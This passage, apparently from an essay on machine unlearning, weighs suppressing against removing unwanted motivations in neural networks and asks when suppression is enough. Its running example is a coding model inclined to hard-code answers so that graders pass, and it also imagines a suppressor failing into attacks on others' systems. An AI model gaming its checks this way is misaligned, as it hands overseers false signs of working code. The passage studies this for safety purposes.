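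The intentional stance is less helpful for networks whose purposes we don't know. Anyone taking it begins by assuming that the agent is mostly rational and wants what it ought to want. Armstrong and Mindermann's results show how much conclusions about an agent's desires depend on such assumptions. The stance also describes a system as it is, not how further training would change it. Lee and colleagues' two students would have nearly the same beliefs and desires on Dennett's view, but one relearned Korean much faster. Developers need a way to describe that difference, whether or not they call it a motivation.

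A more practical argument for dropping removal as a goal comes from *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in which Lee suggests that the search for robust unlearning that takes little compute may be misguided, because the goal itself may be incoherent given how neural networks learn. The compute needed for robust removal should grow with the amount of structure in the network that has to change. Lee suspects that no method will avoid this in dense networks, but acknowledges having no formal argument for it.

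If Lee is right, removal takes a lot of work, but it is still a coherent idea. Lee's claim that easier methods produce suppression while robust removal takes more work depends on the distinction between the two. The conclusion may also be too pessimistic for motivations, since removing one might require breaking only a few connections.

### When suppression is enough

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses if the model doesn't reproduce the unwanted material under expected conditions. They say developers can even prefer suppression to removal when it meets the practical requirements. This is reasonable for the coding model if its weights stay fixed, its tasks resemble those in penalty training, and people check its programs. An occasional hard-coded answer would then do little harm, whereas trying to remove the motivation might damage the model's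 ability to audit graders.

How far a method must go beyond suppression depends on who has access to the model and what they might do with it. Ren and colleagues say that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while Shankar and colleagues require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. They have different situations in mind. A company that keeps its weights private can block many harmful answers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can change or retrain the model.

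Once a model's weights are published, someone who wants it to hard-code can train it to do so, whether the original motivation was removed or suppressed. Removing the motivation therefore gives little protection against deliberate misuse, and developers worried about misuse need to limit the model's capabilities. Removal protects mainly against accidents, such as a customer fine-tuning the model on harmless data and unknowingly weakening a suppressor.

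If a legal duty to delete data covers the influence of particular records, changing the model's behavior doesn't satisfy it. As Thudi and colleagues argue, an auditor would have to check the procedure that produced the network.

Suppression is riskiest when a model acts on its own in unfamiliar situations and a single failure could be serious. A suppressor that fails in one of every 10,000 tasks would fail about 100 times in a million. That may be acceptable if each failure is a hard-coded program that a reviewer can reject, but not if each is an attack on someone else's computer system. For failures that serious, a low average rate in familiar tests is not enough. Developers would need evidence from situations chosen to make the suppressor fail, along with safeguards that don't depend on the model's own motivations.
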